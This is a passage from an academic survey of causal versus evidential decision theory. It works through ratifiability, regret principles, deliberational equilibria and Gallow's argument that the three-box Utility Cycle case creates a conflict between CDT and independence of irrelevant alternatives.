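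Another blog post, *Dicing with death*, suggests that people favour the toss because they assume some option must be rational and can see that neither city is. If no option is rational, the fact that the cities are irrational doesn't support the toss. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but people who toss survive half the time and everyone else dies, which looks like a reason to toss whether or not some option must be rational.

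Spencer and Wells devised the Frustrater, which leaves out the randomising. As Borchert and Spencer restate it in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, the agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate her.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
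| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the predictor never errs, D is 0 for each box and 40 for the envelope. U(A) and U(B) add up to 100, so at least one of them is always 50 or more, and CDT always recommends a box. The envelope isn't ratifiable either, because each box is worth $50 if the agent supposes that she takes the envelope. The case also requires that she has no free coin to toss. Using one to choose between the boxes would win her $50 on average however the predictor had divided the money, and even an evidentialist would prefer that to the envelope.

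Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that a risk-averse causalist can choose the envelope because it guarantees $40, while a box may be empty. This makes sense of that choice but seems less helpful in Dicing with Death, where an agent who buys the toss may still lose everything and also pays the fee. Solomon accepts that risk aversion can't fully explain such cases.

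### The Psychopath Button

The best-known case of this kind, from Egan (2005), *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, involves no predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Let success be worth 10 to Paul, his own death −100 and leaving things as they are 0. Suppose he would be 95% confident that he is a psychopath if he learned that he presses, and 1% confident if he learned that he doesn't. If he starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that he will press, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.057. The causal value of pressing is then 0.943 × 10 − 0.057 × 100 = 3.73, so under CDT he should press. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because Paul would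 be choosing an option that he confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Egan reports that nearly everyone shares this intuition about the button, but that some people don't share it about a companion case, in which a would-be assassin probably has a brain lesion that spoils her aim.

Pressing is not ratifiable, because if Paul presses, the value of pressing falls to −94.5, below the 0 he would get by refraining. Refraining isn't ratifiable either, because if he refrains, he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 8.9. Pressing fails by a much larger margin, but ratifiability doesn't depend on the size of the margin.

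In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. But the main argument for M was that it dominates L, and pressing does not dominate refraining, so someone could accept M for that reason and still reject pressing. Other defenders of CDT deny that it tells Paul to press. According to Schwarz, a rational causalist would end up undecided about the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath. On the figures above, CDT ranks the two options equally when Paul thinks there is about a 9% chance that he will press. Bales (2020) argues that, on a popular account of intention, Egan's objection fails if the options a decision theory evaluates are intentions. Neither reply leads to the simple advice most people expect, which is to leave the button alone.

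### A ratifiable option that looks wrong

One might settle for a weaker rule that prefers ratifiable options when there are any and otherwise goes by D. This rule tells Paul not to press. Anil Gupta's Three-Option Smoking Lesion is a counterexample to it. An agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Various lesions influence both what people smoke and what is good for them, so that cigar smokers would be better off with cigarettes, cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, and both would be worst off not smoking. Non-smokers are best off as they are. These numbers fit the description:

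| | Supposing she smokes cigars | Supposing she smokes cigarettes | Supposing she doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Not smoking | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In Gupta's case, not smoking is the only ratifiable option. Yet an agent torn between cigars and cigarettes would be foolish to give up both merely because choosing either makes the other look better. In the published 2007 version of the paper, Egan took the case to refute every form of ratificationism.

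A causalist might not be persuaded by the complaint that smokers can expect 50 and non-smokers only 10. The complaint compares values of D, just as the case for L does, and an agent who is sure she won't smoke is right to think smoking would be worse for her. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives a sharper example, called Reunion in Babylon. Death, a perfect predictor, has relatives in Babylon who will catch the agent if she goes there. If Death predicted Babylon, they will catch her wherever she goes. She would rather die in Aleppo, where her friends live, than in Damascus.

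| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is the only ratifiable option, because nothing does better on the supposition that she goes there. But it never does better than Aleppo or Damascus, and each of them does better than Babylon unless Death predicted Babylon. If she gives the other predictions any chance, Aleppo and Damascus both weakly dominate Babylon. So no decision theory can permit only ratifiable options, forbid weakly dominated ones, and always permit some option. This argument doesn't rely on comparing values of D, and it should worry a causalist more than Gupta's does.

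Free mixing would help here too. *Back to ratificationism?* describes an agent who can take a black box, take a white box, or refuse both and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw black, he put $2 in the black box and $1 million in the white one. If he foresaw white, he put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white one. If he foresaw refusal, he left both empty. Refusing is the only ratifiable plain option. But if his prediction is as likely to be black as she is to choose black, being undecided, but leaning about 99.9% towards white, is also ratifiable and worth about $999. A rule that picks the ratifiable option with the highest D would select this undecided state, but only if she can be undecided without penalty.

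### Four versions of the rule

If mixing isn't available, how well the condition works depends on how it is used. Used as a veto, it forbids every unratifiable option. It could instead be used only to break ties between options with equal causal expected value. The resulting theory always gives advice, but nearly always the same advice as plain CDT. The rule that Gupta's case refutes is stronger than a tie-breaker but weaker than a veto, because it ranks ratifiable options above unratifiable ones and uses D to choose within each group.

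Johan Gustafsson proposed a revised ratificationism in 2011 to give the expected answers about both the Psychopath Button and the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. One way to get those answers is to weaken the test and then repeat it. An option survives a round if it has the highest causal value on the supposition that the agent chooses some remaining option, whether that option or another. When no more options drop out, she picks the survivor with the highest D. In the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, cigars are best supposing she smokes cigarettes, and cigarettes are best supposing she smokes cigars, so both survive. Not smoking also survives, but its D is only 10. Repeating the test removes options that are best only on the supposition of an option already eliminated. If L were best only on the supposition of some third option that is never best itself, the third option would drop out in the first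 round and L in the second.

The table gives each rule's verdict when the agent has only the plain options.

| | Newcomb's problem | Psychopath Button | Three-Option Smoking Lesion | Dicing with Death | Frustrater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | M | Nothing permitted | Don't smoke | Nothing permitted | Nothing permitted |
| Tie-breaker for CDT | M | Depends on her beliefs | Depends on her beliefs | A city | A box |
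| Ratifiable options first, then D | M | Don't press | Don't smoke | Buy the toss | The envelope |
| Repeated elimination, then D | M | Don't press | Smoke | A city | A box |

No rule gives the popular answer in all five cases. Repeated elimination comes close, and it never selects a strictly dominated option, because no supposition makes such an option best. It rejects the toss and the envelope for the same reason, since whatever the agent believes about the state, some other option is better. A causalist could accept this reason and give up the popular answers in those two cases.

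Putting ratifiable options first does better on those two cases, but it can make the agent choose a dominated option. Borchert and Spencer add a fourth option to the Frustrater, paying $20 for the envelope, and double the money in the boxes. A second predictor has put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box if he foresaw that she would pay. No option is ratifiable. If both predictors are perfect, D is 0 for either box, 40 for taking the envelope and 60 for paying for it, so the rule requires her to pay $20 for an envelope she could take for free. Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who favours M in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the envelope here without paying, and none of the four rules permits that.

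## Avoiding foreseeable regret

Ratifiability concerns what an agent would prefer if she learned only which option she has chosen. Regret principles concern what she would prefer once she knows more about the world, for instance after looking inside the boxes. EDT has trouble with regret principles, and CDT with ratifiability. An evidentialist who learns that she has taken L can still rank L above M by their D values, but she will wish she had taken M when she sees the contents. A causalist facing Death can receive outside news about him without foreseeing a change of mind, but learning her own choice makes her want to reverse it.

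### Desire Reflection

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) adopts the maxim that rational people never foresee regretting their decisions. Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose someone can either take $40 or bet on a fair coin and win $60 for a correct call. She should take the $40, since each bet is worth only $30 on average. But she knows that once the coin lands, she will wish she had made the winning bet.

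Arntzenius's principle of Desire Reflection avoids this problem by averaging. It requires an option's current value to the agent to equal the value she expects it to have for her later. The bet on heads satisfies the principle because it is worth $30 to her now and will be worth either $60 or nothing after the toss, with equal probability. She can also foresee a change in her tastes without violating the principle, but she violates it if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

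Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which forbids mismatches that arise only from learning. He asks us to imagine a friend who started with the same beliefs and values as the agent and has since learned more. The friend can't pass on the information but can give advice, and surely the agent should take it. The agent's better-informed future self is in the same position.

CDT satisfies this weak version. Suppose the agent is about to receive one of several pieces of evidence, I. The value she expects X to have afterwards is

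the sum, over all I and K, of P(I) × P(K | I) × V(X, K).

For each state K, the sum of P(I) × P(K | I) over every I is P(K), and evidence does not change V(X, K), so the total is U(X). This argument fails for EDT because D uses the probability of K given X, and the average of the agent's later conditional probabilities need not equal her present one. Arntzenius imagines an agent who types her choice into a computer and sees what the boxes hold before anyone carries out the instruction. In Gallow's game, D is 90 for L and 20 for M before she looks. If she thinks the two predictions are equally likely, she expects D after looking to average 50 for L and 60 for M.

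A proof in the blog post *Desire Reflection* is compatible with this result, though it seems to contradict it. The proof shows that if an agent's beliefs meet a similar reflection condition, then X is worth x to her now, given that it will be worth x to her later. EDT also averages the later values of L, 100 and 0, but it weights them by their probabilities given L, 0.9 and 0.1, whereas Arntzenius uses unconditional probabilities. An evidentialist can therefore say that Arntzenius's principle assumes the causalist's way of averaging. She still has to admit that she will prefer M whatever she sees. But that is the old argument from the better-informed self, so the regret principle adds little in Newcomb's problem.

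### The baseball bets

Arntzenius's other example has no dominant option. Mary has to bet on every game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the games.

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

Both theories favour betting on the Yankees. Suppose that before each bet, someone who perfectly predicts both Mary's bets and the games tells her whether she will win. If Mary is an evidentialist and hears that she will lose, D is −2 for betting on the Yankees and −1 for betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, D is 1 for the Yankees and 2 for the Red Sox. She bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of 70 cents a game, when she could have made an average of 70 cents by ignoring the announcements. She also violates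 Weak Desire Reflection, because before the announcement she favours the Yankees while knowing that she will favour the Red Sox whatever she hears.

According to Arntzenius, a causalist will ignore the announcements and always back the Yankees. His argument needs the assumption, which he states in a footnote, that she has no opinion about which bet she will make. Suppose instead that she was 90% confident she would back the Yankees, and that before the announcement her bet was no evidence about who would win. She then hears that she will lose. Either she backs the Yankees and the Red Sox win, or she backs the Red Sox and the Yankees win, and each case has the same prior probability (0.9 × 0.1). She should therefore think the teams equally likely to win, and U then favours backing the Red Sox.

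### Ahmed and Price's reply

The baseball bets were meant to answer the complaint that causalists end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) raise two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, and it draws on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that actions affect the past. A simple case shows a difficulty of this general kind. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and Mary would back the Red Sox if told she will win and the Yankees if told she will lose. The predictor can't tell her truly which will happen, because either announcement would make itself false. The example therefore works only if there are no bettors like Mary, but nothing seems to rule them out.

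Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports Ahmed's view that we should compare people who have the same information when they choose. Among bettors who hear that they will win, Red Sox bettors get $2 and Yankees bettors get $1. Among those who hear that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2, so the Red Sox bettors do better in both groups. Yankees bettors do better overall only because they hear that they will win nine times out of ten. Causalists give much the same explanation of why people who take L leave with more money.

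Schwarz answers that grouping people by their information amounts to assuming EDT. He would hold fixed the facts outside the agent's control, but concedes that he can't justify this without begging the question either. Wells has his own money argument against EDT, but in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* he also finds Arntzenius's subtly unsound. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any pair of theories there are cases in which one earns more on average than the other. The 70 cents is therefore a weak objection to EDT, and the foreseeable change of mind is a better one if the example is coherent.

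In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) also find it odd to have predictions about whether bets will win, and they offer a case with no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

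If John pays, the red light in front of him may be one he rigged earlier, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. An evidentialist who cares much more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar will therefore pay. Yet those who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and John can foresee that he will wish he had kept his money once he knows how the coin landed. This seems a stronger case against EDT than the baseball bets.

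### Deliberating until nothing shifts

CDT's own difficulty is that deciding is a way of learning something. Arntzenius says he has no strong intuition about whether to press Egan's Psychopath Button. What troubles him is that a causalist will regret either decision as soon as she takes it into account. His remedy builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent changes her mind by degrees:

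1. She works out U for every option, using her present probabilities.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her probability of choosing that option. The result is the value of the status quo.
3. She becomes more confident that she will choose options worth more than the status quo and less confident about those worth less. She adjusts her probabilities for the states to match.
4. She repeats these steps until nothing shifts.

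This is deliberational CDT. The asymmetric version of Death in Damascus from *Tournament Decision Theory* illustrates how it works. The agent's friends and family live in Aleppo, so being there is worth an extra 100 to her whether she lives or dies.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Be in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Be in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Suppose Death predicts perfectly, and let a be the agent's probability of choosing Aleppo. Then a is also her probability that Death is in Aleppo, so U(Aleppo) = 1,100 − 1,000a and U(Damascus) = 1,000a. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) describes one updating rule that multiplies each option's probability by that option's value divided by the value of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. If she starts out 30% confident of choosing Aleppo, the status quo is worth 0.3 × 800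 + 0.7 × 300 = 450, and her new probability is 0.3 × 800/450, or about 0.533.

| | Probability of Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 800 | 300 |
| After one round | 0.533 | 567 | 533 |
| After two rounds | 0.548 | 552 | 548 |
| After three rounds | 0.550 | 550 | 550 |

She settles at 55% Aleppo and 45% Damascus, where 1,100 − 1,000a = 1,000a. Arntzenius proves that such a resting point exists if there are finitely many options and states and the updating rule is continuous. The proof resembles the one for mixed options, but she needs no coin, because the probabilities are her degrees of belief about what she will do.

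A decision problem can have several resting points. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, the agent is at a resting point if she is certain she will take either one of the options, and where she ends up can depend on where she starts. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is always at a resting point with the highest value. Weatherson notes that this makes Arntzenius's theory agree with EDT in such cases.

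The addition causes trouble for his own baseball example. A deliberating causalist who is told that she will win her bet is certain that whichever team she backs will win. Backing the Yankees is then a resting point worth $1, and backing the Red Sox is one worth $2, so Arntzenius's rule selects the Red Sox. She therefore never wins a bet on the Yankees, so whenever they win, she must have bet on the Red Sox and lost $1. Even if she wins $2 on every other game, she averages −$0.70, the same as the evidentialist. The causalist who profits in Arntzenius's example has no opinion about which bet she will make, but his theory requires her to have one.

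### From a state of belief to a choice

Suppose the agent is now 55% confident that she will go to Aleppo. She still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow, and it isn't obvious how she should choose. Arntzenius accepts that his theory evaluates her beliefs about her actions, not the actions themselves, which he calls "odd, to say the least". He doesn't mean that she should let a chance device choose for her, since she rarely has one, and having one would change her decision problem.

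*Tournament Decision Theory* raises the objection that this replaces a practical question with one about belief. It also describes a possible reply that combines the theory with David Velleman's view that a decision is a kind of belief that makes itself true. On that view, being 55% confident of Aleppo counts as a decision of sorts. But this reply requires a controversial account of what decisions are, and a partial decision still doesn't settle which road she should take.

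Joyce answers more directly that both cities are worth 550 at the resting point, so the agent may go to either, and it doesn't matter how she picks. He also denies that deliberation is an addition to CDT. A blackjack player who is free to look at her face-down card shouldn't ask for another card before looking. Likewise, an agent shouldn't act on her first estimate of U while she can still learn about the effects of her options by noticing which one she now favours.

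This answer permits choices that the agent knows she will regret. If she picks Aleppo and becomes certain of it, she will value Aleppo at 100 and Damascus at 1,000. Joyce holds that foreseen regret counts against an option only if it lowers the option's expected value now. Suppose an expert warns someone that she will deeply regret eating a certain pepper. The warning tells her that the pepper is painfully hot, so she has reason not to eat it. The agent facing Death learns nothing comparable, because she has already allowed for the possibility that her choice will turn out badly. She thinks there is a 55% chance that Death is in Aleppo, in which case going there costs her 900, and a 45% chance that he is in Damascus, in which case going there costs her 1,100. Both products are 495. (Some rival theories choose by comparing the sizes of such regrets, while the no-regret algorithms of machine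 learning limit a total built up over many rounds.)

Joyce's position is clearer than Arntzenius's. Arntzenius can say that the agent doesn't regret the state in which her deliberation settles. But she will regret going to either city if she learns her choice in time, and when people worry about regret, they usually mean regretting the trip.

### Should Aleppo win outright?

Many people think the agent should go to Aleppo. If Death is going to find her in either place, she might as well be with her friends, and D is 100 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus. Deliberational CDT cancels this advantage. The extra 100 makes her more confident that she will go to Aleppo, and therefore that Death is there, until the two cities are worth the same. If the bonus is b, she settles on a probability of 0.5 + b/2,000 of going to Aleppo. With a bonus of 900, she is 95% confident that she will go to Aleppo, both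 cities are worth 950, and she may still go to Damascus and die alone. She rules out Damascus only when the bonus reaches 1,000, at which point Aleppo is at least as good wherever Death is.

The asymmetry can also lie in Death's accuracy. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes a Death who is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus but only 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. The agent cares only about surviving. When she is 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo, she gives herself a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the two options have equal causal value. Yet 40% of those who go to Aleppo survive, compared with 10% of those who go to Damascus.

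Joyce discusses this kind of objection using Egan's example of an assassin who may have a brain lesion that would make her miss. Shooting is worth 10 if she has no lesion and −30 if she has one, and refraining is worth 0. Her deliberation settles when her probability of having the lesion is 25%, and then she may shoot or refrain. Most people say she should refrain. Joyce suspects that this judgment reflects a bias towards the status quo, and suggests that people grow less comfortable with refraining if the victim is about to murder ten innocent people. He still holds that she may shoot even if nearly everyone who shoots misses, because nearly everyone who refrains would have hit the target.

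Status quo bias is a less convincing explanation of the preference for Aleppo in Gallow's case, because the agent has to travel whichever city she chooses. Joyce could reply that the survival rates are just values of D, which causalists already disregard when they take M. But M dominates L, whereas Damascus doesn't dominate Aleppo, so a causalist can go by the survival rates here and still take M.

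## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A theory can also go wrong by giving conflicting verdicts on two menus. In a story that Gallow attributes to Sidney Morgenbesser, a man choosing between steak and chicken orders the steak. When the waiter tells him that there is also fish, he switches to chicken. This looks irrational, because the fish gives him no reason to prefer chicken to steak.

### Two conditions with one name

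The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which economists know as Amartya Sen's property alpha, requires that an impermissible option remain impermissible when new options are added. For example, if a diner may not choose chicken when the only other dish is steak, he may not choose it when fish is also available. IIA does allow a new option to make an old one impermissible by being better than it, as the fish would if the diner loved fish.

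In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski uses the same name for a different condition, which applies to theories that rank options by an overall score. Whether X scores higher than Y must depend only on four numbers: the values of X and Y given that the agent chooses X, U_X(X) and U_X(Y), and their values given that she chooses Y, U_Y(X) and U_Y(Y). CDT can violate this four-value condition even if the menu never changes. In Death in Damascus, the four numbers stay fixed, but CDT's verdict changes with the agent's confidence about where she will go.

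Podgorski proves that hardly any theory except EDT meets the four-value condition. Suppose the values in some problem are as follows, where each letter can be any number.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On learning that she takes A | p | r | p |
| On learning that she takes B | q | s | u |
| On learning that she takes C | p | t | p |

The four numbers that bear on A and C are all p, so neither can score higher than the other. A and C must therefore compare with B in the same way. But the comparison of A with B depends on p, q, r and s, while the comparison of C with B depends on p, s, t and u. The two results have to agree whatever q, r, t and u are, so only p and s, which are D(A) and D(B), can make a difference. Apart from odd theories, such as one that ranks all options equally, only EDT compares options in this way. Anyone who takes M in Gallow's two-box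 game must therefore reject the four-value condition, at least for overall scores.

Property alpha looks like a more modest requirement, and a causalist might hope to keep it. From here on, "IIA" refers only to property alpha.

### When a new option carries information

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In Gallow's adaptation of one of Sen's cases, a guest at her boss's house is offered soda or beer and chooses soda, because she doesn't want to look like a drunkard. When the boss offers soda, beer or whiskey, she chooses beer, so as to seem neither too straight-laced nor too intemperate. Her choices follow the same pattern as the diner's, but they make sense because she values a drink for the signal it sends. The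 offer of whiskey changes the signal that choosing beer sends, and she also learns something from the offer about how her boss will react to that choice.

One could reply that beer with whiskey on offer is a different option from beer without it, so IIA doesn't apply. This seems right about the guest, but the diner could equally say that chicken when fish is on the menu is a different option from chicken when it isn't. If every change of menu creates new options, no option appears on two menus, and no choices can violate IIA.

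We therefore need a rule for when a smaller decision is part of a larger one, or in Gallow's term, a subdecision of it. He starts with a rule he calls the Simple View. It requires that we can match the options and states of the smaller decision with options and states of the larger one so that

1. each option has the same value in each state, and
2. each state has the same probability given each option.

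The guest's decision fails the first test because the whiskey changes how much she values beer. If the diner cares only about what he eats and learns nothing about the kitchen from the fish, his decision passes both tests, so his excuse doesn't hold.

### Three boxes

Gallow's main example, Utility Cycle, also passes both tests. An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has already put $100 in one box and a bill for $100 in another, and the agent must pay the bill if she takes the box containing it.

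| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever box she takes, there is an 80% chance that he predicted it and a 10% chance that he predicted each of the others.

| | Chance he predicted A | Chance he predicted B | Chance he predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she takes A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
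| If she takes B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| If she takes C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Let a, b and c be her probabilities of taking boxes A, B and C. Then U(A) = 70(c − b), U(B) = 70(a − c) and U(C) = 70(b − a). No box is ratifiable, because whichever box she is sure she will take is worth 0 and another is worth 70: B if she is sure of A, C if she is sure of B, and A if she is sure of C.

Now suppose C is no longer available. Whether she takes A or B, there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected her to take C. B is $100 better than A if he predicted A or B, and $200 worse if he predicted C. B's expected advantage is therefore 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, however confident she is of taking either box, so a causalist should say that she must take B. The three boxes are symmetrical, so by the same reasoning she must take C when only B and C are available, and A when only C and A are.

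These verdicts depend on only a small part of CDT, which Gallow calls Minimal CDT. When an agent has just two options, and one has the higher causal expected value whichever she supposes she will choose, Minimal CDT requires her to choose that one. It doesn't apply to Death in Damascus, so philosophers who reject CDT's treatment of that case can still accept Minimal CDT. Gallow, Podgorski, Joyce and Arntzenius all accept it.

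The following three requirements can't all hold:

1. The agent obeys Minimal CDT.
2. The agent obeys IIA, with the Simple View of subdecisions.
3. Every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

Suppose that A is permissible when all three boxes are available. By IIA, A is also permissible when only A and B are available, but Minimal CDT requires B in that case. If B is permissible, the same conflict arises with C, and if C is permissible, it arises with A. Every theory that agrees with CDT in these clear two-option cases must therefore violate IIA or treat Utility Cycle as a rational dilemma.

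Evidentialists avoid the conflict by rejecting the first requirement. D is 0 for every box, so an evidentialist may take any box from any of the menus. EDT satisfies IIA in general under the Simple View, because removing an option from a menu doesn't change D for the options that remain. An option with the highest D therefore still has the highest D after other options are removed.

### The same boxes in two steps

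A related condition compares choosing from a full menu with choosing from it in stages. The normal form of a decision problem treats each complete course of action as a single option, while the extensive form sets out the choices one after another. Gallow uses a weak version of normal-form extensive-form equivalence (NEE). On this version, if an agent may pass over X when she chooses from X, Y and Z, she may also decline X when the alternative is to choose between Y and Z later. The condition applies only if she is certain that she will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. For example, if the diner may order steak from the full menu, he may turn down the fish when the waiter offers it first and lets him choose between steak and chicken afterwards.

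Suppose someone offers the agent box A first. If she declines it, she will choose between B and C, and she knows she will then take C. Her first choice is in effect between A and C, so under Minimal CDT she must take A. Now suppose the first offer is B. If she declines, she will choose A over C, so her first choice is in effect between B and A, and she must take B.

The two verdicts together contradict NEE if at least one box is permissible when she chooses from all three at once. If B is permissible in that choice, she may pass over A, so NEE allows her to decline A when it comes first, but Minimal CDT requires her to take it. If B is impermissible, another box is permissible, so she may pass over B. NEE then allows her to decline B when it comes first, but Minimal CDT requires her to take it.

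### Paying to switch

Gallow shows that the agent can also lose money in this way. An assistant will fetch whichever box she names, and the predictions now concern the box that he ends up taking. She asks for A. Before leaving, the assistant says that C is no longer available, but that for $60 he will take B instead of A. If a is her probability of staying with A, the values are

- U(stay with A) = 70a − 70
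- U(switch to B) = 70a − 60.

Switching is always better by 10, so she pays. Yet she could have had B for nothing by asking for it at the start.

Knowing about the offer in advance makes no difference. If she asks for B, the assistant will offer to switch to C for $60, and if she asks for C, he will offer to switch to A for $60. She will accept either offer. Her final box gives her an 80% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $100, which averages zero, so she loses $60 a round on average. Whatever he predicted, she would have been $60 better off if she had asked for her final box at the start and refused to switch.

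She will even pay to change the order of the offers. Suppose B comes first if she pays $60, and A comes first if she doesn't. She knows she will take B if she pays and A if she doesn't, so she faces the same choice as before and pays. She could have kept her money, declined A and then taken B.

Causalists can't blame this loss on the predictor, as they do in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who was indifferent between each pair of boxes would face exactly the same boxes and keep the $60. Gallow accepts the loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource even though each acts rationally. The agent who names a box can't bind her later self, who hears the offer, and each self does the best she can on her own. He adds that evidentialists end up predictably poorer in some other series of choices. This may show that the loss is no reason to prefer EDT,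 but it doesn't give the agent a reason to be content with paying for something that was free a moment ago.

### Giving up IIA

A causalist can reject IIA, as Ralph Wedgwood and David James Barnett do. An agent faces only one menu at a time, so she needs only a ranking for that menu to make her choice. The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* also grants that a new option can change how the others rank, but it objects that benchmark theory lets this happen in cases where the new option clearly shouldn't matter.

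Someone who rejects IIA but still wants to make that complaint needs a way to tell acceptable violations from unacceptable ones. Podgorski proposes a theory that compares options in pairs, and shows that under it, adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible. This condition is weaker than IIA, but the diner still violates it if he shouldn't order the fish.

The weaker condition also commits causalists to permitting all three boxes in Utility Cycle if they permit any. Suppose a theory permits A but forbids C when all three boxes are available. The condition implies that A stays permissible once C is removed, but Minimal CDT then requires B. By the same argument, the theory cannot permit B but forbid A, or permit C but forbid B. This result seems sensible because the boxes are symmetrical, and Podgorski's theory has the same result.

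The verdict is harder to accept when the boxes aren't symmetrical. Podgorski discusses Three Crates, a case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden in which the predictor never errs.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, Podgorski's theory requires B, which is never worse than A and may be better. C beats B because C is worth more if we suppose she takes B, and the two are worth the same if we suppose she takes C. A beats C for a similar reason. The comparisons therefore form a cycle, and when all three options are available the theory permits each of them, including A, which B weakly dominates. Podgorski thinks this is defensible in a puzzling case. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist would have to take C, the only ratifiable option, though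 it can never pay more than $1. Even so, many causalists take M because it dominates L, and they may be reluctant to let a third option make a dominated one permissible.

### Accepting a dilemma

The causalist could instead say that Utility Cycle has no permissible option, as Harper does about similar decisions. IIA then holds, since each box is impermissible in one of the two-box choices and stays impermissible when the third box is added. NEE causes no trouble either, because its argument assumed that if the agent may not take B, she may pass over it, and in a dilemma she may do neither.

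This reply is easier to accept if she has a free device that gives each box a one-third chance and leaves the predictor equally likely to have expected each. Using the device is then ratifiable, as the free coin toss was in Death in Damascus. However, a dilemma on the full menu does not address the $60, because the assistant's offer leaves her with only two options, and Minimal CDT gives a clear verdict about them.

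### Is the two-box choice part of the three-box choice?

Gallow wants to keep both IIA and Minimal CDT without accepting a dilemma, so he rejects the Simple View. He denies that the choice between A and B is a subdecision of the choice among A, B and C.

An obvious reason to agree is that the agent might take C when it is available. If c is her confidence that she will take it, the chance that the predictor predicted C rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.7c. B's advantage over A then falls from 70 to 70 − 210c, so A is worth more than B if c is greater than one-third. Adding the third box changes her opinion about what is in the other two, even though it doesn't change their contents.

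Gallow nevertheless refuses to build this explanation into the definition of a subdecision. The definition could require that the agent's probability of choosing A, and her probability of choosing B, be the same in both decisions. But these probabilities add up to 1 in a choice between A and B, and they add up to 1 in the three-box choice only if she is certain that she won't take C. IIA would then never apply to an agent who leaves every option open, which would make the condition empty.

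Another way to define a subdecision would be to require that the states have the same unconditional probabilities in both decisions. This doesn't make IIA empty, but those probabilities change as the agent deliberates. Every decision is a subdecision of itself, so a decision whose state probabilities have changed would count as a different decision. The agent could then leave a decision merely by thinking about it, and she would be wasting her time deliberating about a problem she will no longer face when she chooses. Gallow finds this hard to make sense of.

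Gallow's own rule, No New Cycles, keeps the two tests of the Simple View and adds a third, which requires that the extra options in the larger decision not form a cycle of pairwise rational preferences with the original options. A preference between two options is pairwise rational if it would be rational to have it when only those two were available. In Utility Cycle, the agent should prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Adding C to a menu of A and B therefore creates a cycle, so C is not an irrelevant alternative. According to Gallow, the presence of C gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B, namely that A is preferable to C and C to B. The same rule blocks the argument from NEE, because each first choice in the two-step problems is in effect a choice between two boxes, and adding the third box again creates a cycle.

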